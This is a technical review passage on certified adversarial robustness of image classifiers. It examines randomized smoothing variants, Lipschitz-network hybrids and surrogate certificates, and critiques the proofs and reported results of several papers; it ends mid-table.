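When the networks in an ensemble differ in quality, it might help to weight them unequally. SWEEN, a 2020 method by Chizhou Liu and others, learns the weights from data. Horváth and colleagues point out that SWEEN did not account for sampling error in individual certificates, so its original results describe average robustness. When Yang and colleagues certified SWEEN on CIFAR-10, it did about as well as equal weights, with certified accuracy of 54.4% against 53.6% at radius 0.5 and 28.3% against 29.2% at radius 1.

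*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates the weights that minimise the variance of the margin. It extends the variance model to networks with different training methods. For two networks with margin variances b and d and covariance c, the best weight for the first is (d − c)/(b + d − 2c). The printed solution has the wrong sign for the covariance, so with b = 1, d = 2 and c = 0.8 it gives 0.61 instead of the correct 0.86.

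The measured benefit is small. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.554 for one network, 0.572 for two with equal weights and 0.576 for two with calculated weights, while the time per certificate rose from 18.0 to 26.3 seconds. The weights also depend on the image, and calculating them takes so many extra network runs that the reported time is only long enough to do it once per image, not for every noisy copy. The certificate has the same gap as LVM-RS's because a perturbed image may get different weights.

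Liu and colleagues also mixed training methods within an ensemble. At σ = 0.5, one network trained with their own method, AdvMacer, and two trained with SmoothAdv had an average radius of 0.783, compared with 0.772 for three AdvMacer networks. At σ = 0.25, the mixture had a smaller average radius than the three AdvMacer networks, 0.572 compared with 0.583. Mixing AdvMacer with MACER, a method that trains for a large estimated radius, gave 0.723 to 0.728 at σ = 0.5, below the 0.742 of a single AdvMacer network. However, those mixtures classified 64% to 65% of clean images correctly, compared with 58% for the single network, so they did better on harder images despite their lower average radius.

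## Certificates that rest on an approximation or an estimated constant

Some methods avoid slow sampling or loose Lipschitz bounds by putting an approximate value into a correct radius formula. The resulting radius is guaranteed only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

### Retraining a network to match its own average

Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, try to train a network whose output at x equals the average of another network's outputs over noisy copies of x. Their method, HeatSmoothing, uses the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out in a material:

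∂u/∂t = (σ²/2) · Δu.

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u along all coordinates. If u equals f at time 0, then at time 1 u equals the average of f over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Solving the equation therefore smooths f without sampling.

No grid can cover an input space with thousands of dimensions, so Campbell and colleagues solve the equation by training. They divide the time into five steps of length h = 1/5. Each step replaces the current network f_k with a network v that satisfies

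v − f_k = (hσ²/2) · Δv.

The same v minimises the integral, over all inputs, of

½(v − f_k)² + (hσ²/4) · ‖∇v‖².

The first term keeps v close to the current network, and the second penalises steep slopes. Training replaces the integral with an average over the training images and needs no labels, because f_k supplies the targets. After five rounds, a single forward pass approximates the Gaussian average. The linear radius 1.25σ(p_A − p_B) follows from the Lipschitz constant of a Gaussian average. The proof of this radius uses a constant twice as large as necessary and ignores the fall in the leading score, but the two errors cancel.

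### Why the retrained network is not an exact average

The radius is valid if the retrained network is exactly the Gaussian average of class weights between 0 and 1. Even a perfect solution of the five steps would not quite meet this condition, because the Gaussian noise it averages over would have a random variance. This can raise the Lipschitz constant by 8%. The penalty on CIFAR-10 was ten times as strong as the derivation requires, so in this ideal case the extra smoothing would more than offset the increase.

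A more serious problem is that training penalises slopes only at the training images. The derivation assumes that the data are spread almost uniformly, but real images occupy a tiny part of the input space. At σ = 0.1, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5 from it, where the training loss does not constrain the network.

Suppose the original network is flat in a tiny neighbourhood of every training image, as a very confident softmax network nearly is. Setting v = f_k then makes both loss terms zero for any σ, so retraining changes nothing. The formula would still give a radius of up to 0.125 at σ = 0.1, even for an image only 0.01 from the decision boundary.

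Campbell and colleagues give no bound on the approximation error, but such a bound would make a valid certificate possible. If every class score of v were provably within e of the exact average at every input, the gap between two scores could be off by 2e at x and by another 2e at x + δ. The prediction would then be safe within a radius of 1.25σ(p_A − p_B − 4e). The median radius on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a gap of 0.75, so e would have to be below 0.19 for an image with that radius to keep a positive one.

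### Radii, attacks and remaining samples

The table compares median linear radii with the median length of the perturbations found by DDN, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a network. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-34s with σ = 0.1, and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s with σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, an attack succeeds only when the correct class drops out of the top five.

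| Network | CIFAR-10, radius | CIFAR-10, attack | ImageNet, radius | ImageNet, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeatSmoothing | 0.094 | 0.54 | 0.076 | 1.03 |
| Noise training, sampled | 0.087 | 0.45 | 0.200 | 1.21 |
| SmoothAdv, sampled | 0.090 | 0.48 | 0.160 | 1.15 |
| Undefended | – | 0.49 | – | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, HeatSmoothing's median radius is slightly larger than those of the sampled methods, although all three are close to the formula's limit of 0.125. On ImageNet, its median radius is less than half that of ordinary smoothing. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to stopping training early, after five rounds of about two days each. The attacks give no sign that the CIFAR-10 radii are too large, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a radius is valid, and medians don't show whether the radius is valid for each image.

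The paper's curves of certified accuracy still appear to depend on sampling. Campbell and colleagues ran CERTIFY on the retrained network and left out only the first sample of noisy copies, which picks the candidate class. On a CPU, certification took 13.60 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.74 seconds for ordinary smoothing. This 1% reduction matches the first sample's share of the 10,100 noisy copies. The certificates are valid for the retrained network's average over fresh noise, not for its single-pass prediction. Only classification became much faster, taking 0.005 seconds compared with 0.048.

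*Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) cut the retraining to one epoch. The network's top-five accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 86.1%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary smoothing and 78.8% for SmoothAdv. The paper describes the network as certified with a single evaluation, but its experiments use the same version of CERTIFY, with 1,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. The new loss is also further from the heat equation, because it compares softmax outputs but penalises the slopes of the raw scores.

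### Replacing the noisy copies with a linear model

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* aims to certify networks that have never seen noisy images, and to do so without running them on noisy copies. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last hidden layer would respond to small input changes if the response were linear.
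2. Under this linear model, Gaussian noise on the image produces approximately Gaussian raw scores, centred on the clean scores. Compute their covariance, and add a term for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class weights that sum to 1. The conversion formula, called the Laplace bridge, ignores correlations between the classes.
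4. Draw 100,000 sets of weights from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the largest weight, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the probit radius.

Drawing from a distribution over ten classes takes much less computation than running a network. On a data-centre GPU, the time per CIFAR-10 certificate fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a compact network.

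However, the Clopper–Pearson bound in the last step covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples. It does not cover the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real network's votes, which drawing more samples does not reduce. The paper's theorem concerns only the third step. Its proof assumes that the Dirichlet distribution exactly matches the mean and covariance of the class weights, but for ten classes these contain 54 independent numbers, and a Dirichlet distribution's ten parameters are too few to match them. The theorem's error bound also contains an unknown constant, and the method does not subtract the error from p_A.

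The linear model is a poor approximation at the noise levels in the experiments. The derivation assumes small perturbations, but at σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are at an ℓ2 distance of about 28 from the original. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at this noise level for networks trained only on clean images, except where noted.

| Dataset | Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
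|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Real sampling | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Real sampling, noise-trained | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace bridge | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet | Real sampling | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Laplace bridge | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

These results show that most of the certificates are wrong, although the paper presents the results as stronger certified robustness without noise training. A positive radius implies that the predicted class wins more than half of the votes under noise. With 100,000 real votes, CERTIFY detects nearly every such majority, and it found one for the correct class on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The Laplace bridge certifies one on 85.4%, so it is wrong on about 77% of the test set.

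The radii are not credible for the unsmoothed network either. In experiments by Campbell and colleagues, the DDN attack fooled an undefended ResNet-34 on half of the CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of at most 0.49, but the Laplace bridge certifies 81% of images at radius 0.5 on a ResNet-110 that is also undefended.

Training with noise raises the sampled accuracy at radius 0 from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowers the accuracy that the Laplace bridge reports. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* attributes the decline to a poorer fit of the approximation. A simpler explanation is that the method mostly measures how confident the network is on the clean image. Its radii are estimated certificates, and comparing them with real votes on a few hundred images would have revealed the error.

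### Predicting the votes and calibrating the error

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison part of its method. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the distribution of votes under noise from the clean image. The training targets are the actual vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its last layer. *Accelerated Smoothing* predicts votes in a similar way but has no calibration.

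The calibration step uses M further images not used to train the surrogate. For each image, let q be the surrogate's highest predicted vote share. Real noisy copies of the image give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true share of that class, with allowed error β, and the residual is q minus this bound. The method sorts the residuals and sets the offset δ to the residual with rank (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, or to zero if that residual is negative. For a new image, it returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

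If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 residuals, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability at most β, so q − δ is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If the bound is valid and q − δ is above one half, the surrogate predicts the same class as the smoothed classifier, since no other class can have a majority.

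This guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's, which limits the chance of error to α for each image. Park and colleagues limit the error only on average over images, so the method can fail every time on one kind of image as long as it rarely fails on others. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* makes the same distinction. The surrogate can also overestimate a vote share by any amount, whereas when a Clopper–Pearson bound from 10,000 copies fails, the true share is usually only slightly below it.

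The main experiments allow a total error of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. The 25% applies to all images, including those with no positive radius. If only half of the images get a positive radius, up to half of those radii could be invalid. A lower total error requires a larger offset and more calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images, as on CIFAR-10, γ cannot be below 1/1001, so adding β puts the total above the usual 0.1%.

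At this 25% level, the surrogate certifies almost as many images at radius 0 as sampling does:

| Dataset | Sampling, 10,000 copies | RRISE | Calibrated predictor modelled on *Accelerated Smoothing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% | 17.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The 72.8% exceeds the 70.9% of CIFAR-10 images on which sampling finds a majority for the correct class, so about 2% of the images must have invalid certificates. That is well within the 25% that the average guarantee allows. The small gap between RRISE and sampling does not rule out invalid certificates either, because errors on some images can offset missed certificates on others.

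The certificate also does not protect the deployed prediction. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but the system returns the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so its prediction may change when the image is perturbed. It may also output a large radius for the changed prediction, because an image chosen by an attacker does not come from the calibration distribution. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring or recalibration when the input distribution changes, but neither stops an attacker from changing a single image. Protection against attacks would still require running the smoothed classifier on noisy copies of the image.

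Producing the training targets for CIFAR-10 takes 10,000 runs of the base network for each of 50,000 images, or 500 million runs in total. Compared with sampling that uses 10,000 runs per certificate, the method saves computation after about 50,000 certificates. Park and colleagues put the break-even point against two adaptive sampling methods at about 210,000 and 180,000 certificates, but dividing 500 million by their own averages of 5,883 and 7,281 runs per image gives about 85,000 and 69,000. Voráček's betting method needed an average of 531 runs at radius 0.5, though with a different network and noise level. At that average, break-even would take more than 900,000 certificates.

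### Estimated local Lipschitz constants

The 2025 theorem of Delattre and colleagues uses the base network's Lipschitz constant L to enlarge the probit radius, so applying it requires a value for L. They estimate L by using gradient ascent to search for the steepest slope within 0.15 of an image. The table compares these estimates with the product of the layers' constants.

| Network | Training noise | Estimated local constant | Product bound |
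|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

Training with noise makes both networks less steep near the images. For ResNet-110, however, the product bound is higher at noise of 1 than without noise, even though the estimated constant is 62 times smaller. These estimates are only lower bounds on L, because a search can miss steeper slopes.

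Delattre and colleagues used these estimates to study why smoothed classifiers withstand larger attacks than their certificates guarantee. They took the LiResNet trained with noise of 0.5, smoothed it with σ = 0.12, and compared three curves on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images: ordinary certified accuracy, certified accuracy with the estimated constants, and accuracy under a 40-step attack. The estimated constants moved the certified curve closer to the attack curve. Delattre and colleagues conclude that ignoring Lipschitz continuity explains part of the gap, but state that the new curve is an approximation, not an exact guarantee.

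The closer match is weak evidence that the estimated radii are correct, because overestimating the radii would also move the certified curve towards the attack curve. The attack curve is only an upper limit on the true robustness. Delattre and colleagues did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, and they expect that a direct or stronger attack would lower the attack curve.

Sampling accounts for another part of the gap. With 10,000 copies and the confidence intervals in this experiment, the ordinary radius cannot exceed about 0.34 at σ = 0.12, even if the classifier gives the same answer with full confidence on every copy. Using L = 4.8 can add at most 1/(2L) ≈ 0.10, so a certificate of this kind cannot exceed about 0.44, however robust the classifier is.

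The experiment makes a second, less important approximation. The theorem uses the largest probit-scale constant in a ball around x, but Delattre and colleagues use only the constant at x. With two classes this is safe if L is correct, because the constant decreases as the leading score falls towards one half. With more classes, the leading score can fall below one half before another class overtakes it, and the constant then rises again.

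### What a sound bound would need

LiResNet may already have a sound bound. Its product bound of 6 holds at every input, including the noisy copies, if each layer's constant is a true upper bound. At σ = 0.12 and a score near one half, L = 6 enlarges the radius by about 8%, compared with 13% for the estimate of 4.8. Certifying with the product bound would therefore keep more than half of the gain and give an ordinary probabilistic certificate. For ResNet-110, the product bound is so large that the gain would be practically zero.

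A local bound would have to hold at every point of a region, so measuring the slope at many noisy copies of the input is not enough, even with a confidence interval. A network with hard votes has slope zero at practically every copy, yet its smoothed score can fall as fast as the general bound allows, because the network's output changes only at a boundary that no copy hits exactly.

The region also has to contain the noisy copies of x and of every perturbed input that the certificate covers. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, but for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, a ball of radius 7.5 around x contains all but about one in 100 million noisy copies of any input within 0.3 of x. A class weight that is L-Lipschitz inside the ball can be extended beyond it with the same constant, and replacing the real weight with this extension changes a smoothed score by at most the share of copies outside the ball.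 Allowing for that share at both x and the perturbed input would make the certificate valid while weakening it almost imperceptibly.

Proving a useful bound on such a large ball is the hard part, since its radius of 7.5 is 50 times the distance within which Delattre and colleagues searched. They call for certified local bounds and cite 2021 work by Huang and colleagues as a starting point. Local bounds for ReLU networks typically improve on the product bound by identifying units that stay on or off throughout the region. Few units are likely to stay fixed across a ball this large, so the local bound may be hardly smaller than the global one.

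## Experiments that combine Lipschitz networks with noise, and how much they gain

A network built from layers with known Lipschitz constants has a bound on its own constant L that holds at every input, so randomized smoothing can use that bound without estimating L locally. In the few experiments on such combinations, researchers have put the Lipschitz constant into the formula for the radius, put the noise inside a Lipschitz network, and added the scores of a robust network to those of an accurate one.

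### One network, three certificates

In the most controlled test, Delattre and colleagues (2023) certified the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways. They used the small version of Sandwich, a design by Wang and Manchester that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, and trained it on images with noise of σ = 0.4.

The first certificate divides the network's margin on the clean image by √2 · 5. The second averages generalised sparsemax weights, with total r = 3, over 10,000 noisy copies and divides the average margin by √2 times the smoothing constant. The third divides the same average margin by √2 times the smaller constant from the erf bound. Delattre and colleagues chose σ = 3/(5√π) ≈ 0.34, where the erf bound gains most. At that noise level the smoothing constant is also 5, and the erf bound's constant is 3.95. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

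| Radius | Lipschitz constant alone | Smoothing alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.19 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 46.2 |
| 0.25 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 39.1 |
| 0.28 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 35.1 |
| 0.42 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 21.9 |
| 0.50 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Seconds per image | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The combination does best at every radius, and it leads by 11 percentage points at a radius of 0.25. Its certificates are probabilistic, with α = 0.001, and take 225 times as long to compute as the deterministic ones. They are still valid, because the network's construction guarantees the Lipschitz constant of 5.

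The table's 32.0% for smoothing at radius 0.19 (31.99% in the paper) looks wrong. The last two columns divide the same margins by 5 for smoothing and by 3.95 for the combination, so each image's combined radius should be about 1.27 times its smoothing radius. The 39.1% of images that the combination certifies at 0.25 should therefore have smoothing radii of at least 0.197, and smoothing should certify at least 39.1% at 0.19. The entry may be a misprint for 39.99%, which would fit the neighbouring values and cut the combination's lead at 0.19 from 14 points to 6.

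The result at radius 0.5 is zero because the weights sum to 3, which limits the margin to 3 and the smoothing radius to 3/(√2 · 5) ≈ 0.42. The combined radius can reach 0.54. The deterministic certificate uses the raw scores, which have no such limit.

A more important limitation is that the smoothing baseline uses the linear radius. The average weights, divided by 3, also determine a probit radius, which is at least 0.25 for every image whose combined radius is at least 0.29. Interpolating in the last column suggests that ordinary probit smoothing would certify at least 34% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 28.2% from the linear formula. This would remove more than half of the combination's 11-point lead. At radii of about 0.42 and above, the probit radius is at least as large as the combined radius for every image, so the combination has no advantage.

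A fairer test would use the probit scale both with and without the constant of 5. In this experiment, Lσ/r ≈ 0.56 for a single class weight. At that value, knowing L enlarges the radius of an uncertain prediction by about 13%, half of the 26% in the published comparison. Nobody appears to have run this test on a network with a proven constant.

The comparison with the deterministic certificate is also hard to interpret. Smoothing alone has the same constant of 5 but certifies 8 points more at radius 0.14, so for many images the average margin under noise must be larger than the margin on the clean image. This is probably because the network was trained with strong noise. A network trained for large margins on clean images would do better in the first column and perhaps worse in the other two. The network is also weak. At radius 0.5, the combination certifies 13.5% of images, while the noise-trained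 ResNet-110 of Cohen and colleagues certified 43%.

### Noise inside a Lipschitz network

The second design builds the noise into the layers. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, call it HyCAS. They replace the convolutional layers of a ResNet with blocks that process the features in three parallel streams:

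- One stream applies a convolution divided by an estimate of its spectral norm.
- Another applies a convolution with random Gaussian weights, which the network redraws during use and also divides by an estimated norm.
- The third removes fine detail with a cosine transform, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, and then applies a normalised convolution.

Each stream then multiplies every feature by a random number between 1 and 2. The network combines the streams using learned weights that sum to 1 for each channel. Training also adds Gaussian noise to the image itself.

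Dhar and colleagues argue that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Each stream starts with a core of constant 1, and adding the randomly scaled copy at most doubles distances, so each stream has a constant of at most 2 for any fixed draw of the noise. They say that taking a weighted average of the streams, or averaging over the random draws, cannot raise this bound. If the average raw scores have constant 2, a perturbation δ shrinks the margin by at most 4‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than a quarter of the margin. This last step is conservative, because the formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues divides the margin by 2√2 instead of 4, which would make every radius 41% larger.

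The constant of 2 is not proven. A bound of 2 for one block does not carry over to a stack of them, because two blocks in sequence can stretch distances by a factor of 4, and twenty by about a million. In an appendix, the constant of the whole network is estimated as the product of the block bounds, and the last layer is scaled down until the result is at most 2. That would work if the block bounds were right, but it would shrink the margins by the same enormous factor, and a certified radius of 1 would still require a margin of 4.

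The block bounds are also too small. They would hold if the streams were averaged with the same weights in every channel, but HyCAS gives each channel its own weights. Suppose one direction of the input feeds channel 1 in the first stream, channel 2 in the second and channel 3 in the third, and each channel takes nearly all its weight from the matching stream. The combined output then contains the signal in three separate channels, so its length grows by a factor of √3. The printed formula for the block also adds another randomly scaled copy after combining the streams, which can double the constant again.

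The proof also assumes that the random multipliers do not depend on the input, but in the appendix HyCAS computes them by adding noise to attention maps, which depend on the features. If a multiplier rises from 0 to 1 as a feature moves from 10 to 10.1, their product rises from 0 to 10.1, about a hundred times the change in the feature. The norm estimates for the random convolutions can also be too low, because they come from two steps of the power method, which approaches the norm from below, and are averaged over the images in a batch.

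Most of these faults have simple fixes. Halving each stream's output would give the stream a Lipschitz constant of 1. The rest of the argument would be valid with shared channel weights, multipliers drawn independently of the features, and upper bounds on the norms. Nobody has measured the accuracy of a network with these changes, and until somebody does, the radii from HyCAS's margin formula are estimated certificates.

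The paper is also inconsistent about which certificate it reports. The setup describes the margin formula, with scores averaged over 100,000 draws of the internal noise and no noise on the image. The printed algorithm instead computes a probit radius from noisy votes and a margin radius for one fixed draw of the internal noise, then returns the larger. The two radii belong to different classifiers, so this leaves the same gap in the guarantee as LVM-RS, where a perturbed image may switch to the other classifier and get a different answer. At σ = 0.25, the paper reports 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images certified at radius 2. Those radii must come from the margin formula, because votes from 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius beyond 0.95 at that noise level.

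### Results on photographs and medical images

Dhar and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than every baseline on several datasets. The table shows the best certified accuracy, in percent, over the noise levels tested.

| Dataset | Best baseline, r = 0.5 | HyCAS, r = 0.5 | Best baseline, r = 1 | HyCAS, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | 52.7 | 55.6 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
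| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 57.4 | 61.9 | 34.6 | 38.5 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 58.4 | 61.9 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| Retinal images (EyePACS) | 51.8 | 53.2 | 37.5 | 41.5 |
| Bowel tissue (NCT-CRC-HE) | 60.1 | 63.4 | 34.2 | 36.9 |

Dhar and colleagues report the largest gain, about 7.3 percentage points, on chest X-rays at radius 1. On the retinal images, the gain at radius 0.5 is 1.4 points, smaller than the 2.8-point standard deviation of HyCAS's result over five training runs. The CIFAR-10 figures cover 2,000 test images (every fifth), and the ImageNet figures cover 500 (every hundredth).

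Some baseline figures cannot be right as printed. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, ordinary smoothing cannot certify a radius of 1, yet the paper reports that it certifies 10.5% of skin images and 15.7% of chest X-rays at that radius. On ImageNet, the paper instead understates ordinary smoothing, giving it 48.7% at radius 0.25 and nothing at 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at 0.5. Somebody may have entered the paper's ImageNet results under radii half as large as the true ones. If the same happened at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certifies 36.8% of ImageNet images at radius 1, where the paper shows zero, and HyCAS leads by about 4 points there instead of 41.

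An ablation on CIFAR-10 adds the components one at a time, at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.75. Certified accuracy rises from 32.4% for ordinary smoothing to 36.9% with the normalised convolutions, 40.2% with the random convolutions, 42.3% with the third stream and 44.3% with the full attention noise. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the architecture enlarges the margins. But the full set of additions also increases ResNet-110 from 27.6 million to 57.8 million parameters and multiplies the computation per run by 15.6. At 5.14 milliseconds per run, 100,000 runs take almost nine minutes. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks gains about 8 points at nearby radii with ten times the computation, so the ablation would need a control that uses similar computation to show that the Lipschitz layers matter.

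HyCAS also did better than other defences under attacks that change every pixel slightly. On chest X-rays, with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, it kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 84.5% for the best rival. Dhar and colleagues held the random draws fixed while constructing each attack, then tested it on a fresh draw. An attacker who averages over many draws could do better, and they point out that such attacks have defeated earlier randomized defences.

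### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

A third way to combine the methods leaves both networks unchanged and averages their outputs. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take an accurate network with no guarantee and a robust one that is either Lipschitz or smoothed. If a_k(x) and h_k(x) are their weights for class k, the mixed score is

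(1 − w) · a_k(x) + w · h_k(x),

where w is the share given to the robust network.

The certificate assumes the worst about the accurate network. On a perturbed image, that network might put all its weight on a rival class B, which lowers A's lead in the mixture by 1 − w. The robust network makes up for this as long as its own lead for A, multiplied by w, is larger. So A stays ahead if

h_A − h_B > (1 − w)/w

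at every input within the radius. For w = 0.8, the robust network has to keep a lead of 0.25. For w of one half or less, it would need a lead of at least 1, so no certificate is possible.

Now suppose each of the robust network's class weights has Lipschitz constant L. Its lead starts at M and falls by at most 2L‖δ‖, which gives the radius

( M − (1 − w)/w ) / (2L).

With w = 1, this is an ordinary linear radius. Any smaller w reduces it, so mixing never enlarges the certificate of a given robust network. Mixing instead improves accuracy on clean images, where the accurate network can correct mistakes that the robust network makes with low confidence.

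*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, a shorter companion paper by Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), shows why this works for networks trained on attacked images. When such a network classified an attacked image correctly, the correct class led by 0.77 on average, with a median of 0.93. When it misclassified a clean image, the wrong class led by only 0.43 on average. The accurate network's lead was 0.98 on clean images it classified correctly. With w slightly above one half, the accurate network therefore corrects many of the robust one's mistakes but is less able to overturn its correct answers under attack. These networks had no certificates, so the figures apply only to the attacks that Bai and colleagues tried.

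If the robust network is a smoothed classifier, Bai and colleagues give a radius on the probit scale:

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(w·p_A) − Φ⁻¹(w·p_B + 1 − w) ).

Both w·p_A and w·p_B + 1 − w are Gaussian averages of scores between 0 and 1, so the probit lemma applies to them, and A stays ahead while the first exceeds the second. The resulting radius is valid but much smaller than necessary, because scaling a confident score of 0.99 by w = 0.8 gives 0.79, and the lemma allows a score of 0.79 to fall much faster than w·p_A actually can.

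Applying the lemma to p_A and p_B before the scaling avoids the loss. At distance R, the robust network's lead is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ), and the certified radius is the distance at which this falls to (1 − w)/w. With two classes, the solution is

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w)) ),

so mixing subtracts a fixed amount from the ordinary probit radius. The table compares the formulas for two classes, σ = 0.5 and w = 0.8. The linear column uses the Lipschitz constant √(2/π)/σ, as Bai and colleagues do, which is twice the centred one.

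| p_A | Smoothed network alone | Mixed, linear radius | Mixed, published probit radius | Mixed, lemma applied first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.39 |

The published probit radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(w), or 0.42 here, however confident the smoothed classifier is. The corrected one has no such limit.

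In the main certified experiment, Bai and colleagues mixed smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with an accurate network, a ResNet-152 with 98.5% clean accuracy in one paper and a ConvNeXt-T with 97.25% in the other. They compared each mixture with a smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy as the mixture. With linear radii, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With probit radii, the plain smoothed classifier certified more images. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed classifiers are often correct but unsure far from the original image, and that Lipschitz networks are better suited to mixing.

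The experiment does not support that explanation well. Both comparisons used smoothed classifiers, and only the formula changed. The linear radius gives the mixture an advantage at large radii because the radius cannot exceed about 0.63σ, and the baseline reaches this limit first because it has less noise. The published probit radius puts the mixture at a disadvantage for the reason above. For example, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of up to 0.95 from 100,000 noisy copies, more than twice the mixture's limit of 0.42. With the corrected radius, the mixture might do better than the baseline at large radii. The plotted radii are also estimated certificates, because Bai and colleagues used the plain average over 10,000 noisy copies instead of a confidence bound.

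A later version lets a small network choose w for each image. The certificate still holds if w has a lower limit, because the proof can use that limit. For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues let w range from 0.96 to 1, so the robust network needs a lead of only 0.04. Their CIFAR-100 system reached 85.2% clean accuracy, ten points above the models then listed on the RobustBench leaderboard, and 38.7% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel. The 38.7% is accuracy against known attacks, not certified accuracy.

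### Hybrids against the best systems of each kind

HyCAS is the only one of these designs with published certified accuracies high enough to compete with the best single-method systems. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of smoothed classifiers from earlier sections, using the best noise level at each radius. It also includes SLL, a Lipschitz network from 2023, with the figures Dhar and colleagues report.

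| CIFAR-10 system | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCAS | 85.4 | 70.1 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 23.4 | 12.5 |
| SLL, Lipschitz only | 81.4 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 34.5 | 24.4 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Smoothing, one ResNet-110 | 77.6 | – | 57.2 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 19.4 |
| Smoothing, ten ResNet-110s | 83.4 | – | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 19.8 |
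| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 86.7 | 74.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 | 29.9 | – | – |

From radius 0.5 onwards, a single smoothed ResNet-110 does at least as well as HyCAS, without any Lipschitz layers and with about a fifteenth of the computation per noisy copy. The ResNet figures come from Horváth and colleagues, who trained the networks with noise, with a consistency penalty or against attacks. Dhar and colleagues left the last two methods out of their baselines. Differences of less than a point are not meaningful, because the ResNet results cover only 500 images and the HyCAS results 2,000. The ResNet's 7-point lead at radius 2 is too large to be a sampling effect. It is partly due to the noise levels, as Horváth and colleagues also tried σ = 1 and Dhar and colleagues stopped at 0.5 on this dataset.

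Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser does better than HyCAS up to radius 0.5 and worse at 0.75 and 1. The denoiser figures are those that Delattre and colleagues report for the system by Carlini and colleagues. On ImageNet, the denoiser leads at every radius:

| ImageNet system | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
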